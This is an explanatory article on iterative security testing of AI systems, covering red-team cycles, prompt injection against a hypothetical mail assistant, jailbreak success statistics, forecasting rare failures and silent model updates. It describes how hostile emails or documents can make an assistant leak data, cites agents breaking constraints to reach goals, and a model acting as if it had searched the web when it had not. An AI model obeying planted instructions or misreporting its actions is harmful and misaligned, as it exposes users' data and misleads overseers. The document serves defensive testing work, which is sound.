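# Iterative security testing of AI systems

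## What AI security testing is and what one cycle contains

Security testing of an AI system is the search for ways an attacker could make the system leak data, take actions its owner forbids, or give help it should refuse. Testers attack the system under controlled conditions, by hand or with programs, so that the owner can repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and generates text in reply. Teams test in rounds because a repair changes the system and may not stop variants of the old attack. They attack again after making repairs, often several times before a release, and start over when the next release includes a new model or tool.

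### The system under test

Testers attack the system under test, which consists of the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and safeguards in one fixed configuration. The prompts include the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before any user request. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a search or a payment. Safeguards may be inside the model, as trained refusals, or outside it, as filters and access rules. Changing any of these parts creates a different system under test.

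Suppose a company's staff use a mail assistant that reads an employee's mail and the company's shared documents, answers questions about them, and can send mail in the employee's name. Call the first version the company plans to ship Release A. A tester with access only to the bare language model could get some evidence of whether it writes a fraudulent message on demand. But the tester couldn't find out whether the assistant would mail out a salary file because a message in the inbox contained instructions to do so, since the bare model has no inbox, no salary file and no way to send anything. Testing the bare model can also overstate the risk, because the model may comply with a request that a filter in the finished product would have stopped.

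The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, therefore recommends testing the system as users will meet it. Its *AI security testing* tells testers to send attacks through the interface of the whole system, including its filters, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in real use. Some parts should also be tested directly, without the model. Testers should send forged tool calls straight to the layer that checks permissions, because a rule that exists only in the system prompt is not enforced once someone has manipulated the model. They should also query the document search with different employees' credentials. If the search returns a file that an employee is not allowed to see, the system has failed, even if the model then declines to use the file.

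Much current practice falls short of this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI testers concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect the interactions between models, users and surroundings. *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports OWASP's view, from its criteria for buyers of testing services, that a vendor who examines only model output, without testing tool calls or workflow actions, misses the risks that matter most in systems that take actions.

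### Two kinds of attack, and how to count successes

Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in content that the system reads, in order to turn it from its user's purpose. The attacker writes a mail, a web page or a document and waits for the system to process it. The attack can work because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched text as one run of text, and has no dependable way of telling which words carry authority. (OWASP uses the term more widely. It also counts a user who types an instruction meant to override the system prompt, and calls the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection.)

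A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, for instance by framing the request as role-play or by escalating over many turns. The attacker is usually the user. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests, so it is far more serious than one that unlocks a single answer.

OWASP ranked prompt injection first in the August 2026 edition of its Top 10 risks for language-model applications, as it had in earlier editions. The ranking is based mostly on opinion, with practitioners' votes weighted at 75% and data from 6,639 recorded incidents at 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working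 hard to stop injection, so that few clean successes reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat, and the incident data cannot show which explanation is right.

Within a test, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

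The success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted. Suppose they write 20 hostile emails for the assistant and run each one 10 times, and the assistant obeys the planted instruction in 6 of the 200 attempts. The rate is 3%. But if all six successes came from the same email, that email works 60% of the time, and an attacker who has found it will use it instead of the other 19.

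Testers also need to define what counts as a successful attack. The assistant might say it will send the salary file and then fail to send it, or send it without mentioning it in its reply. OWASP advises testers to check for the downstream effect, here the outgoing email, rather than scan the model's text. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that a success rate from one session may not reproduce, so a usable figure requires repeated runs. It also warns against comparing different applications by success rate alone. A banking chatbot's resistance to attacks unrelated to banking is weak evidence of its security.

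### Red teaming, benchmarks and penetration tests

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method. This makes results comparable between systems, but it also limits the benchmark to attacks its makers thought of. Srivastava and colleagues describe ASTRAL, a tool that generates test prompts automatically and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than static test suites did. A red team can start from a benchmark and then change its attack after seeing the reply, as a real attacker would.

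A penetration test is an authorised attack on conventional software and infrastructure. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* distinguishes conventional red teams, which test whether an attacker can gain access to a system, from AI red teams, which test whether an attacker can get the system to act against its own constraints. The mail assistant shows why the second question needs its own test. It is already authorised to read the documents and send mail, so an attacker doesn't have to break in and only needs a hostile email that gets the assistant to misuse that access.

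A language model can also answer the same input differently on different runs, which penetration testers rarely have to deal with. A failure that occurs in six runs out of ten is still reproducible enough for whoever must repair it, so OWASP asks testers to report reproduction steps together with an observed rate instead of a single pass or fail. SC Media's *AI Red Teamings versus traditional Application Security testing* overstates the difficulty when it calls reproducible exploit development impossible with standard methods. OWASP also asks for conventional testing, because the servers and document parsers around a model have ordinary software flaws that prompting will not reveal.

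### The steps of one cycle

A cycle has nine steps, and each hands something definite to the next.

**Describe the system.** The team writes a description of the planned release, based on its design and configuration. The description specifies the versions and marks every point where less trusted content enters. For Release A, it would include the model version, the system prompt, and the filter on employees' requests. It would also state that the assistant can read whatever the employee using it can read, and can send mail to any address without asking.

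**The team lists the threats.** It uses that description and what is known of attacks elsewhere to build a threat model, a structured account of what it wants to protect, who might attack, by what route and with what effect. The working part of the threat model is the threat list, which ranks the threats and records the defences and tests for each. The team updates the list in response to later findings. Release A starts with three entries.

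| Threat | Attacker | Route | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in mail | Anyone who can write to an employee | Incoming message | Assistant sends company data outside |
| Hidden instructions in documents | Anyone who can edit a shared file | Document that the assistant retrieves | The same, for every employee whose question brings up the file |
| User seeking forbidden help | An employee | Direct request | Assistant drafts, say, a fraudulent message to a colleague |

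**Choosing the tests.** Testers turn the list into a plan that specifies which attacks to run, how many times to run each, what counts as success and how to detect it. OWASP suggests starting with a published collection of attacks, checking that it covers the known strategies, and then tailoring it to the application. The plan should also include harmless tasks, because an assistant that never sends email would block every attempt to steal data by email but would also fail users who need to send it. Testers should first check that each safeguard works under normal conditions. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether it failed because of the attack or never worked.

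**Attack.** The testers run the plan against the system and log every attempt, including those that fail. They test single messages and long conversations separately, because a safeguard that works on the first turn may fail by the tenth. They should also act as adaptive attackers, studying the current defence and changing their method in response. For example, if a filter detects a hostile request, they reword it and try again.

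**Record the findings.** The team extracts findings from the logs. A finding is a reproducible failure, recorded with its conditions and consequences. In the example, the finding is that one hostile email got Release A to send a shared document to an outside address in 6 runs out of 10. Help Net Security notes that OWASP expects a human to verify any high-severity finding. OWASP proposes ranking findings by criteria suited to systems that act on their own: how far the system can go without a person, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. The example scores badly on the last criterion because sent email can't be undone. The findings don't establish whether attacks that nobody tried would succeed.

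**Repair** turns the ranked findings into a changed configuration and a note of the remaining risk. A mitigation is a change to the model or the surrounding system that makes an attack less likely or less harmful. The company could train the model to ignore planted instructions, or it could make the assistant ask the employee before sending anything outside the company. The second repair leaves the model as easy to fool but limits the harm. OWASP's project leads favour that kind of design in the 2026 Top 10. Help Net Security quotes their advice to build the system so that, when someone fools the model, "nothing important breaks." A confirmation step can still fail, because employees who approve forty requests a day stop reading them. OWASP lists this approval fatigue among the things to test.

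**Retest.** The team attacks the changed system with the original mail and variants of it, then repeats the harmless tasks. This provides evidence of whether the repair works and whether it broke anything else. Majumdar and colleagues include this check for new problems in their feedback loop. They argue that without the loop, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

**Decide on release.** Whoever has authority over the release receives the results and the remaining risks, then allows, delays or restricts it. Preferably, this decision follows a release gate, which is a rule fixed beforehand. Under OWASP's criterion, a system fails if the harm from an attack is unacceptably severe given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test set.

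The last step is **monitoring the system in use**. The team reviews logs, user complaints and news of attacks on other companies' systems, and adds incidents and newly discovered attack methods to the threat list. The next cycle's system description and threat list start from this material.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

The nine steps contain two loops that run at different speeds. In the inner loop, also known as the break-fix cycle, a team repeatedly attacks, records, repairs and retests before one release. The company might complete this loop four times in the weeks before Release A. The planned product would stay the same throughout, as would most of the threat list, and only the repairs would change from one round to the next.

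The outer loop runs from release to release and repeats all nine steps. Anything may change between releases, including the model. If the company later connects the assistant to a calendar, meeting invitations become a new route for hidden instructions, and a team that only reran its old mail attacks would never test it. Srivastava and colleagues also say that red teaming has to be cyclical, especially when the application's structure is revised. OWASP asks teams to rerun the tests at least before deployment and to reconsider which attacks to include.

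A team can do well in one loop and badly in the other. It may fix every finding before Release A, then rely on the old results instead of testing the next version. Or it may test every release once but ship with the findings unfixed.

### Where the cycle comes from

Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems by having independent evaluators simulate attackers and identify weaknesses for repair.

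The threat list and the fixed testing stage before a release come from software engineering. In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, then at Microsoft, proposed STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege) for engineers to apply to a design. Microsoft later included threat modelling in its Security Development Lifecycle, along with security testing before release and a plan for responding to flaws afterwards. It required its products to follow this process from 2004. AI developers have adopted the testing more readily than the early analysis of designs. Majumdar and colleagues complain that many AI companies test something already built, although red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out.

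Guidance for AI has gradually specified the steps. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divided the work into four areas, from evaluating the model to analysing its behaviour at runtime. OWASP's *AI security testing* has a general procedure of eight steps, ending with a retest after repair. OWASP's more detailed *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, has a method in eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when the draft was open for public comment. The middle column below follows that description of the draft.

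| Phase of the manual | What testers do in it | Matching step of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set objectives, assemble skills, agree rules of engagement | Describe the system; choose tests |
| Reconnaissance | Infer the design and defences from the system's behaviour | Describe the system |
| Attack surface mapping | Chart entry points, data flows and trust boundaries against known threats | List threats; choose tests |
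| Exploitation | Carry out injections, jailbreaks, data poisoning and other attacks | Attack |
| Persistence | See whether a compromise outlasts the session or reaches restricted actions | Attack |
| Impact assessment | Establish what data leaked, how far the damage extends and how severe it is | Record findings |
| Reporting | Score results reproducibly and write them up for different readers | Record findings |
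| Remediation | Pair each exploit with a detection rule; turn successful attacks into stored tests | Repair; retest; watch in use |

The manual's eight phases match the cycle closely up to the repair, and less closely after it. None of them is a release decision. The manual describes an engagement in which a team receives a target, attacks it and returns the results, and the client decides whether to ship. Retesting has no phase of its own either, although the stored tests that NeuralTrust describes, which developers rerun when the software changes, partly serve the same purpose.

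The manual covers reconnaissance and persistence in more detail than the cycle does. Reconnaissance is useful even to an in-house team that already has the configuration file, because it shows how much of that file an outsider could reconstruct, for example by recognising the model family from the way it refuses unsafe requests. The persistence phase is directly relevant to Release A's second threat. A hostile email reaches the people the attacker sends it to, but an instruction hidden in a shared document stays there after the session ends and can affect every employee whose question brings up that document, until someone finds and removes it.

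## What a single red-team report can show

The hostile email that worked in 6 out of 10 runs on Release A shows that the assistant can leak data by that route, and anyone can check this by sending the email again. A record of failed attacks is harder to interpret, because the assistant may not have the weakness the testers were looking for, or they may have missed it.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, drew the same distinction after its December 2024 workshop on AI testing. CSET (2025) wrote that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does, and that its results are a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. Kaur (2026) explains why in terms of probability in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's research lab. If a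 system cannot produce a certain harmful output, testers will record one only through a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reproduced failure favours "this system has the weakness" over "it does not" by about 100 to 1. A clean result barely moves those odds when the weakness is rare, since the testers would probably have missed it even if it existed.

### Measuring security and improving it

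CSET argues that red teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it." It criticizes companies that promise to red-team a model "for safety", because the public may take this as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

A red-team report can show where a system is weak, but the system stays weak until its developers fix it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested more than 100 products, only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. In one case, the red team found that a video-processing service used an outdated media component. An attacker could upload a malicious file and potentially reach the company's internal resources. The service's developers then updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment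 without network access.

But the developers were acting on the red team's finding. Microsoft went further with its Phi-3 language models, alternating red teaming and mitigation over several rounds. CSET's sentence is therefore right about a single report, but it would mislead if applied to a whole programme in which someone has the duty and the budget to fix what testers find. The video case is still limited evidence of improvement, because the published account describes the repair but no retest. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that mitigations can introduce new risks.

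Even a red-team test in which no attack succeeds yields a number, provided the testers state their assumptions. CSET is therefore less convincing when it says that red teaming of language models, as currently performed, can't provide any quantifiable results about risk.

### What zero successes rule out

Suppose the company has retrained Release A's model to ignore planted instructions. Testers then make 300 attempts with hostile email and none succeeds. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and assume for now that p is the same for every attempt and that the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so

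chance of no success in n attempts = (1 − p)^n

If p were 5%, a clean run of 300 would be almost impossible, at about 2 in 10 million. If p were 0.1%, it would happen 74% of the time. The test therefore rules out the higher rate and says little against the lower one. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the value of p that would produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

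For n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur traces the formal treatment of this zero-success case to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

This bound has 95% confidence, which means that if the true success rate were above it, a test like this one would find no successful attacks less than 5% of the time. Readers often mistake this for a 95% chance that the assistant is secure. The true rate could be anything from zero to about 1%.

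A bound ten times lower requires ten times as many clean attempts, so a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million. Kaur also examines how well a clean result distinguishes between two candidate failure rates, one half the other. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, which is substantial evidence, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. With 100,000 trials, which Kaur uses as a practical ceiling, the comparison becomes uninformative when the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, because a clean result then shifts the odds by less than a factor of two.

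### What repeated attempts give an attacker

A success rate of 1% may sound tolerable, but an attacker whose first email fails can send another. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. After a test of n attempts with no successes, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(k/n), based on the 95% upper confidence bound on the per-attempt success rate.

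| Clean attempts in the test | Highest success rate still plausible | Attacker's chance over 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

An attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did could have a 95% chance of success, however large the test was.

Even without a clever attack, repeating a request can produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several small open models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request from the same model, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

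However, the formula uses a single value of p, while real attacks vary in strength. In the earlier example of 20 hostile emails, one email accounted for the whole 3% success rate. Putting 3% into the formula gives a 95% chance of success in 100 attempts. But if the other 19 emails never work, an attacker who picks one of the 20 at random has only about a 5% chance, however often he resends it, while one who tries each in turn will soon get through.

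Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a distribution of success probabilities across requests instead of a single value. They ran three automated jailbreak methods against two models on 159 harmful requests, then used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The simple formula, applied separately to each request's observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. Its predictions were too low in nearly every case, partly because a request with no success in 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed.

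Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Readers of a report that gives only the first-attempt success rate could therefore misjudge which attack is more dangerous.

### Why the bound covers only the attacks sampled

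The zero-success bound assumes that each attempt is an independent random draw from the population of attacks it describes. Testers seldom sample attacks this way. The 300 attempts on Release A might have been 30 emails sent 10 times each. If the assistant handles a given email much the same way every time, the repeats add little information, and the test is closer to 30 draws than to 300. With 30 draws, the bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

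Attackers don't draw at random either. Suppose one in every 10,000 possible hostile emails works, and works every time. Testers who pick 300 emails at random have a 97% chance of seeing no success, and can then correctly report an average success rate below 1%. But an attacker who finds a working email, perhaps by studying how the assistant responds to near misses, will succeed every time he sends it. The 1% bound applies to the average across all possible emails, so it doesn't limit the success rate of the one he found. His attempts also aren't independent, since he uses each failure to choose what to try next.

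Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the wording adversarial. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test that used only the original wording would have missed this.

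Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming finds extreme failures by concentrating on prompts that work, so it can't estimate how probable those failures are among prompts in general. If an adaptive red team succeeds in 12 of 300 attempts, that doesn't mean 4% of hostile emails would succeed, because the rate depends on when the team found a weakness and how long it kept exploiting it.

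### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Testers may run a few hundred attempts, while a widely used model can receive billions of requests a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behavior at that larger scale from small tests by measuring how close each failed request came to succeeding. Their study, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, was led by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic.

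They start by estimating each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that has produced only refusals may still have a probability of one in a thousand. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous requests. Then they take the ten highest scores in the test and, for each, work out the fraction of requests that scored at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect that at the dangerous end these points lie near a straight line:

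log(fraction of requests scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. In a deployment of n requests, the worst one should lie near the top 1/n of the distribution. Setting the fraction to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst request.

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The experiment used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against the rest of the requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous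 ones. Underestimates are the worse error because they give a developer false confidence.

These results can warn a developer of a problem but are too rough to certify a system. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors stayed below 0.02. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation, instead of the probability of any useful instructions. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

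The mail assistant's testers couldn't apply this method to 300 different emails sent once each, because every observed rate would be zero and there would be no high scores to draw a line from. They would have to run each email many times or get the model's internal probabilities from its developer. Jones and colleagues sampled each request 100 times in the Haiku experiment, and 500 times for substances where too few requests had produced a harmful answer.

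The forecasts also assume that requests in deployment come from the same population as those in the test. The study covered only attackers who do not adapt, and deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. The forecasts therefore extend a test's results to a larger number of similar attacks, but may miss new kinds of attack.

### Later tests and extensions

Angell and colleagues have since made these measurements more efficient. They adjust a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this less safe version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They then estimated the risk of 30% of their paraphrased requests and used the results to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good agreement. This supports using such estimates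 to forecast unseen requests, although both groups came from the same set of paraphrases. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside team that can only use the finished product can't apply it.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method for tests that models almost always pass, which samples more heavily from the inputs most likely to cause failure and then corrects for the uneven sampling. Its estimates had a relative standard error of about 1% for models that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 cases.

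In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a version whose refusals have been removed, measure how often the blends comply with harmful requests, and extrapolate back to the original. The 30-fold reduction applies to sorting requests that never succeeded in 100 tries into those that succeed at least once in 100,000 and those that don't. They also think the straight line in Jones and colleagues' results may reflect how much the prompts in a dataset differ in harmfulness more than how a model's answers vary in a given scenario. If so, a team that writes its test requests differently could get a different line for the same model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the evaluation set.

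OpenAI has compared pre-release forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates seen after release, though for ordinary conversations rather than attacks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated strongly. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated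 environment and the real one.

Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the repeated-attempt formula, the chance is about 10%. None of these studies compares a forecast of attacks on a released system with what real attackers later did.

### What an interpretable report states

A success rate is often quoted as though it belonged to the model. Kaur argues that it depends on the model, the way testers tried to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method together. Changing anything on that list except the model can still change the number. A reader therefore needs to know what the testers did before drawing any conclusion from "0 successes in 300 attempts". For the retrained Release A, the report might contain these entries:

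| Item | Entry for Release A |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Build number of the retrained model; dates of the test |
| Configuration | System prompt; filter on employees' requests; access to everything the employee can read; permission to send mail anywhere without approval |
| Attacker access | Could send email to a test employee; could not see the system prompt or the assistant's replies |
| Effort | Two experienced testers for five days, writing emails by hand, with no automated search |
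| Attempts | 30 different emails, 10 runs each; no successes |
| Scoring | Success means that company data reached an outside test address, confirmed in the outgoing mail log |
| Untested areas | Instructions hidden in shared documents; employees seeking forbidden help |

The version and configuration identify the system that the result describes, which matters more once someone changes that system. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe attacks using a standard form that lists the system, the person the testers imitate, their methods, the weakness and the impact. This form works well for reporting a weakness, but the report of a test that finds none also needs to include the number of failed attempts and the effort behind them, so that readers can tell a serious attempt from a casual one.

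A report should give the number of different emails and the number of runs separately, since "300 attempts" alone could mean a bound of 1% or one of nearly 10%. Scoring needs the same care because the measured success rate can depend on the judge. Feng and colleagues used two automated judges to score the same attack method against Llama-3.1-8B. After 1,000 attempts per request, the success rate was 98% by one judge and 88% by the other.

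Effort is harder to express as a number, because skill matters as well as time. Kaur gives an invented example of an attack campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failure of that campaign is as informative as a clean result on roughly 4,400 benchmark prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. If a campaign breaks 90% of both safe and unsafe systems, its result is no evidence of whether a system is safe. Testers rarely know these rates, but they can also attack an unguarded version of the system, a rough check that CSET suggests for tests of a model's defences. If the 30 emails also fail against Release A without its defences, their failure against the defended version may only mean that the emails were weak.

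The report should list untested areas even when the team had good reasons for leaving them out. CSET notes that a company's predictions about harm shape which scenarios the red team tries, so the company's blind spots carry over into the results. The team can list only the gaps it knows about. For Release A, it knows of a serious one, because 300 unsuccessful attempts by email don't limit how often instructions hidden in a shared document might succeed.

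## Why a test result stops applying after the test

Suppose the report on the retrained Release A is entirely accurate, and six months later a manager cites it as evidence that the assistant resists hostile email. Whether the report still supports that claim depends on what has changed since the test. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* calls a single scan at deployment a point-in-time assessment, because later changes to the model, its data, tools or prompts can introduce weaknesses that did not exist at the time of the scan.

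### The argument in premises

The reasoning behind that remark has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test result is evidence about one configuration of the system, under one set of attacks, at one level of attacker effort, in one environment. (The environment is whatever surrounds the system, such as the documents it reads and the number of people who use it.)
2. Each of these can change after the report, sometimes without any decision by the system's owner.
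3. Such a change can make an attack more likely to succeed, and the old result can't show whether it has.
4. So after such a change, the old conclusion needs new evidence.

When a system changes after a test, nobody knows whether the result still applies until there is new evidence. The system has not necessarily become less secure, and an update may even have fixed a weakness that the test found. The new evidence can come from another test or from an engineer showing that the change could not have affected the result.

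Premise 3 is the one to examine. If changes hardly ever affected security, a company could reasonably go on relying on old reports.

### New model versions

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo by training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Ten harmful examples were enough to break its refusals, and even ordinary, harmless training data weakened them somewhat. A company that fine-tunes its assistant on old correspondence to improve its writing style therefore can't assume the refusals still work.

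Updates by the model's own developer can also make it easier or harder to attack. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. In one method, an attacker model rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive. In the other, it tried many rewrites and developed the promising ones further. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

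| Model | One persuasive rewrite | Search over many rewrites | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 (newest) | 7.63% | 8.75% | 8.19% |

Fable 5 was harder to break than Opus 4.8, but the update to Fable 5.1 appears to have undone that gain. The update also helped in some areas, such as requests concerning child safety, where the search method's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

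Part of the apparent loss is because Fable 5 did not reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts each model answered, the search method succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a modest difference. The gap remained large for the single rewrite, which succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

However, Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised both methods' rates about equally, whereas the single rewrite's rate rose about eighteenfold. This argument isn't fully convincing, because the search method gives a weaker attacker several chances, so a stronger attacker may matter most when it gets only one try. Franco treats only the direction of the change as established, and says that rerunning the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would settle the question.

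*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison, testing older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios with the same four judges. The scenarios measure whether an agent breaks its constraints in pursuit of a goal, with no outside attacker. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both too large for sampling error to explain.

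*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that the third of four generations of Google's open Gemma models was the easiest to attack in each of three runs. Attacks that drew harmful content from one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. So if a team reruns its old attacks on a new model and nearly all of them fail, the new model may still be just as vulnerable to different attacks.

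There is also evidence that newer models are generally safer. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models and found that success rates mostly fell with newer releases. But those methods were already public, so developers may have trained later models to resist them. Overall, the evidence suggests that updates often improve resistance to known attacks but sometimes weaken a model in ways its owner could not have predicted from the version number, which is enough to support premise 3.

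### Hosted models that change without notice

Most companies that build on a language model don't run it themselves. Their software sends requests to a provider's servers through an application programming interface (API). *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the provider can change the model's weights, its safety policies or the systems that run it while the API address stays the same. The company's own records would then show no change.

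In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked what nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose about such changes. All nine offered versioned model names, which let a customer ask for a particular release. But many customers use a general name, or alias, which the provider can point to a newer model. Only two providers published a full list of the version each alias currently pointed to. One alias, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented releases in 19 months.

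The makers of the mail assistant should therefore request a fixed version by name and record it in the test report. This removes a large source of change, but they still have to take the provider's word for what is running. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety evaluation, with the same weights, system prompt and filters. The obstacle is not technical, since Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check that it is identical to the one tested.

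Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their results don't show how often providers make unannounced changes or whether those changes weaken security. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons of model behaviour. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

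A customer can look for such changes by storing a set of requests and repeating them. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for this:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome that a version of the system produces, such as answering, refusing or carrying out an action. D is the probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome. If the company repeats 500 stored requests and 20 now have a different outcome, D is 4%. The provider may have changed something, but the model's outcomes also vary from run to run. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated their questions, the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. The company therefore has to run the old version twice, before an update removes it, to measure its normal variation.

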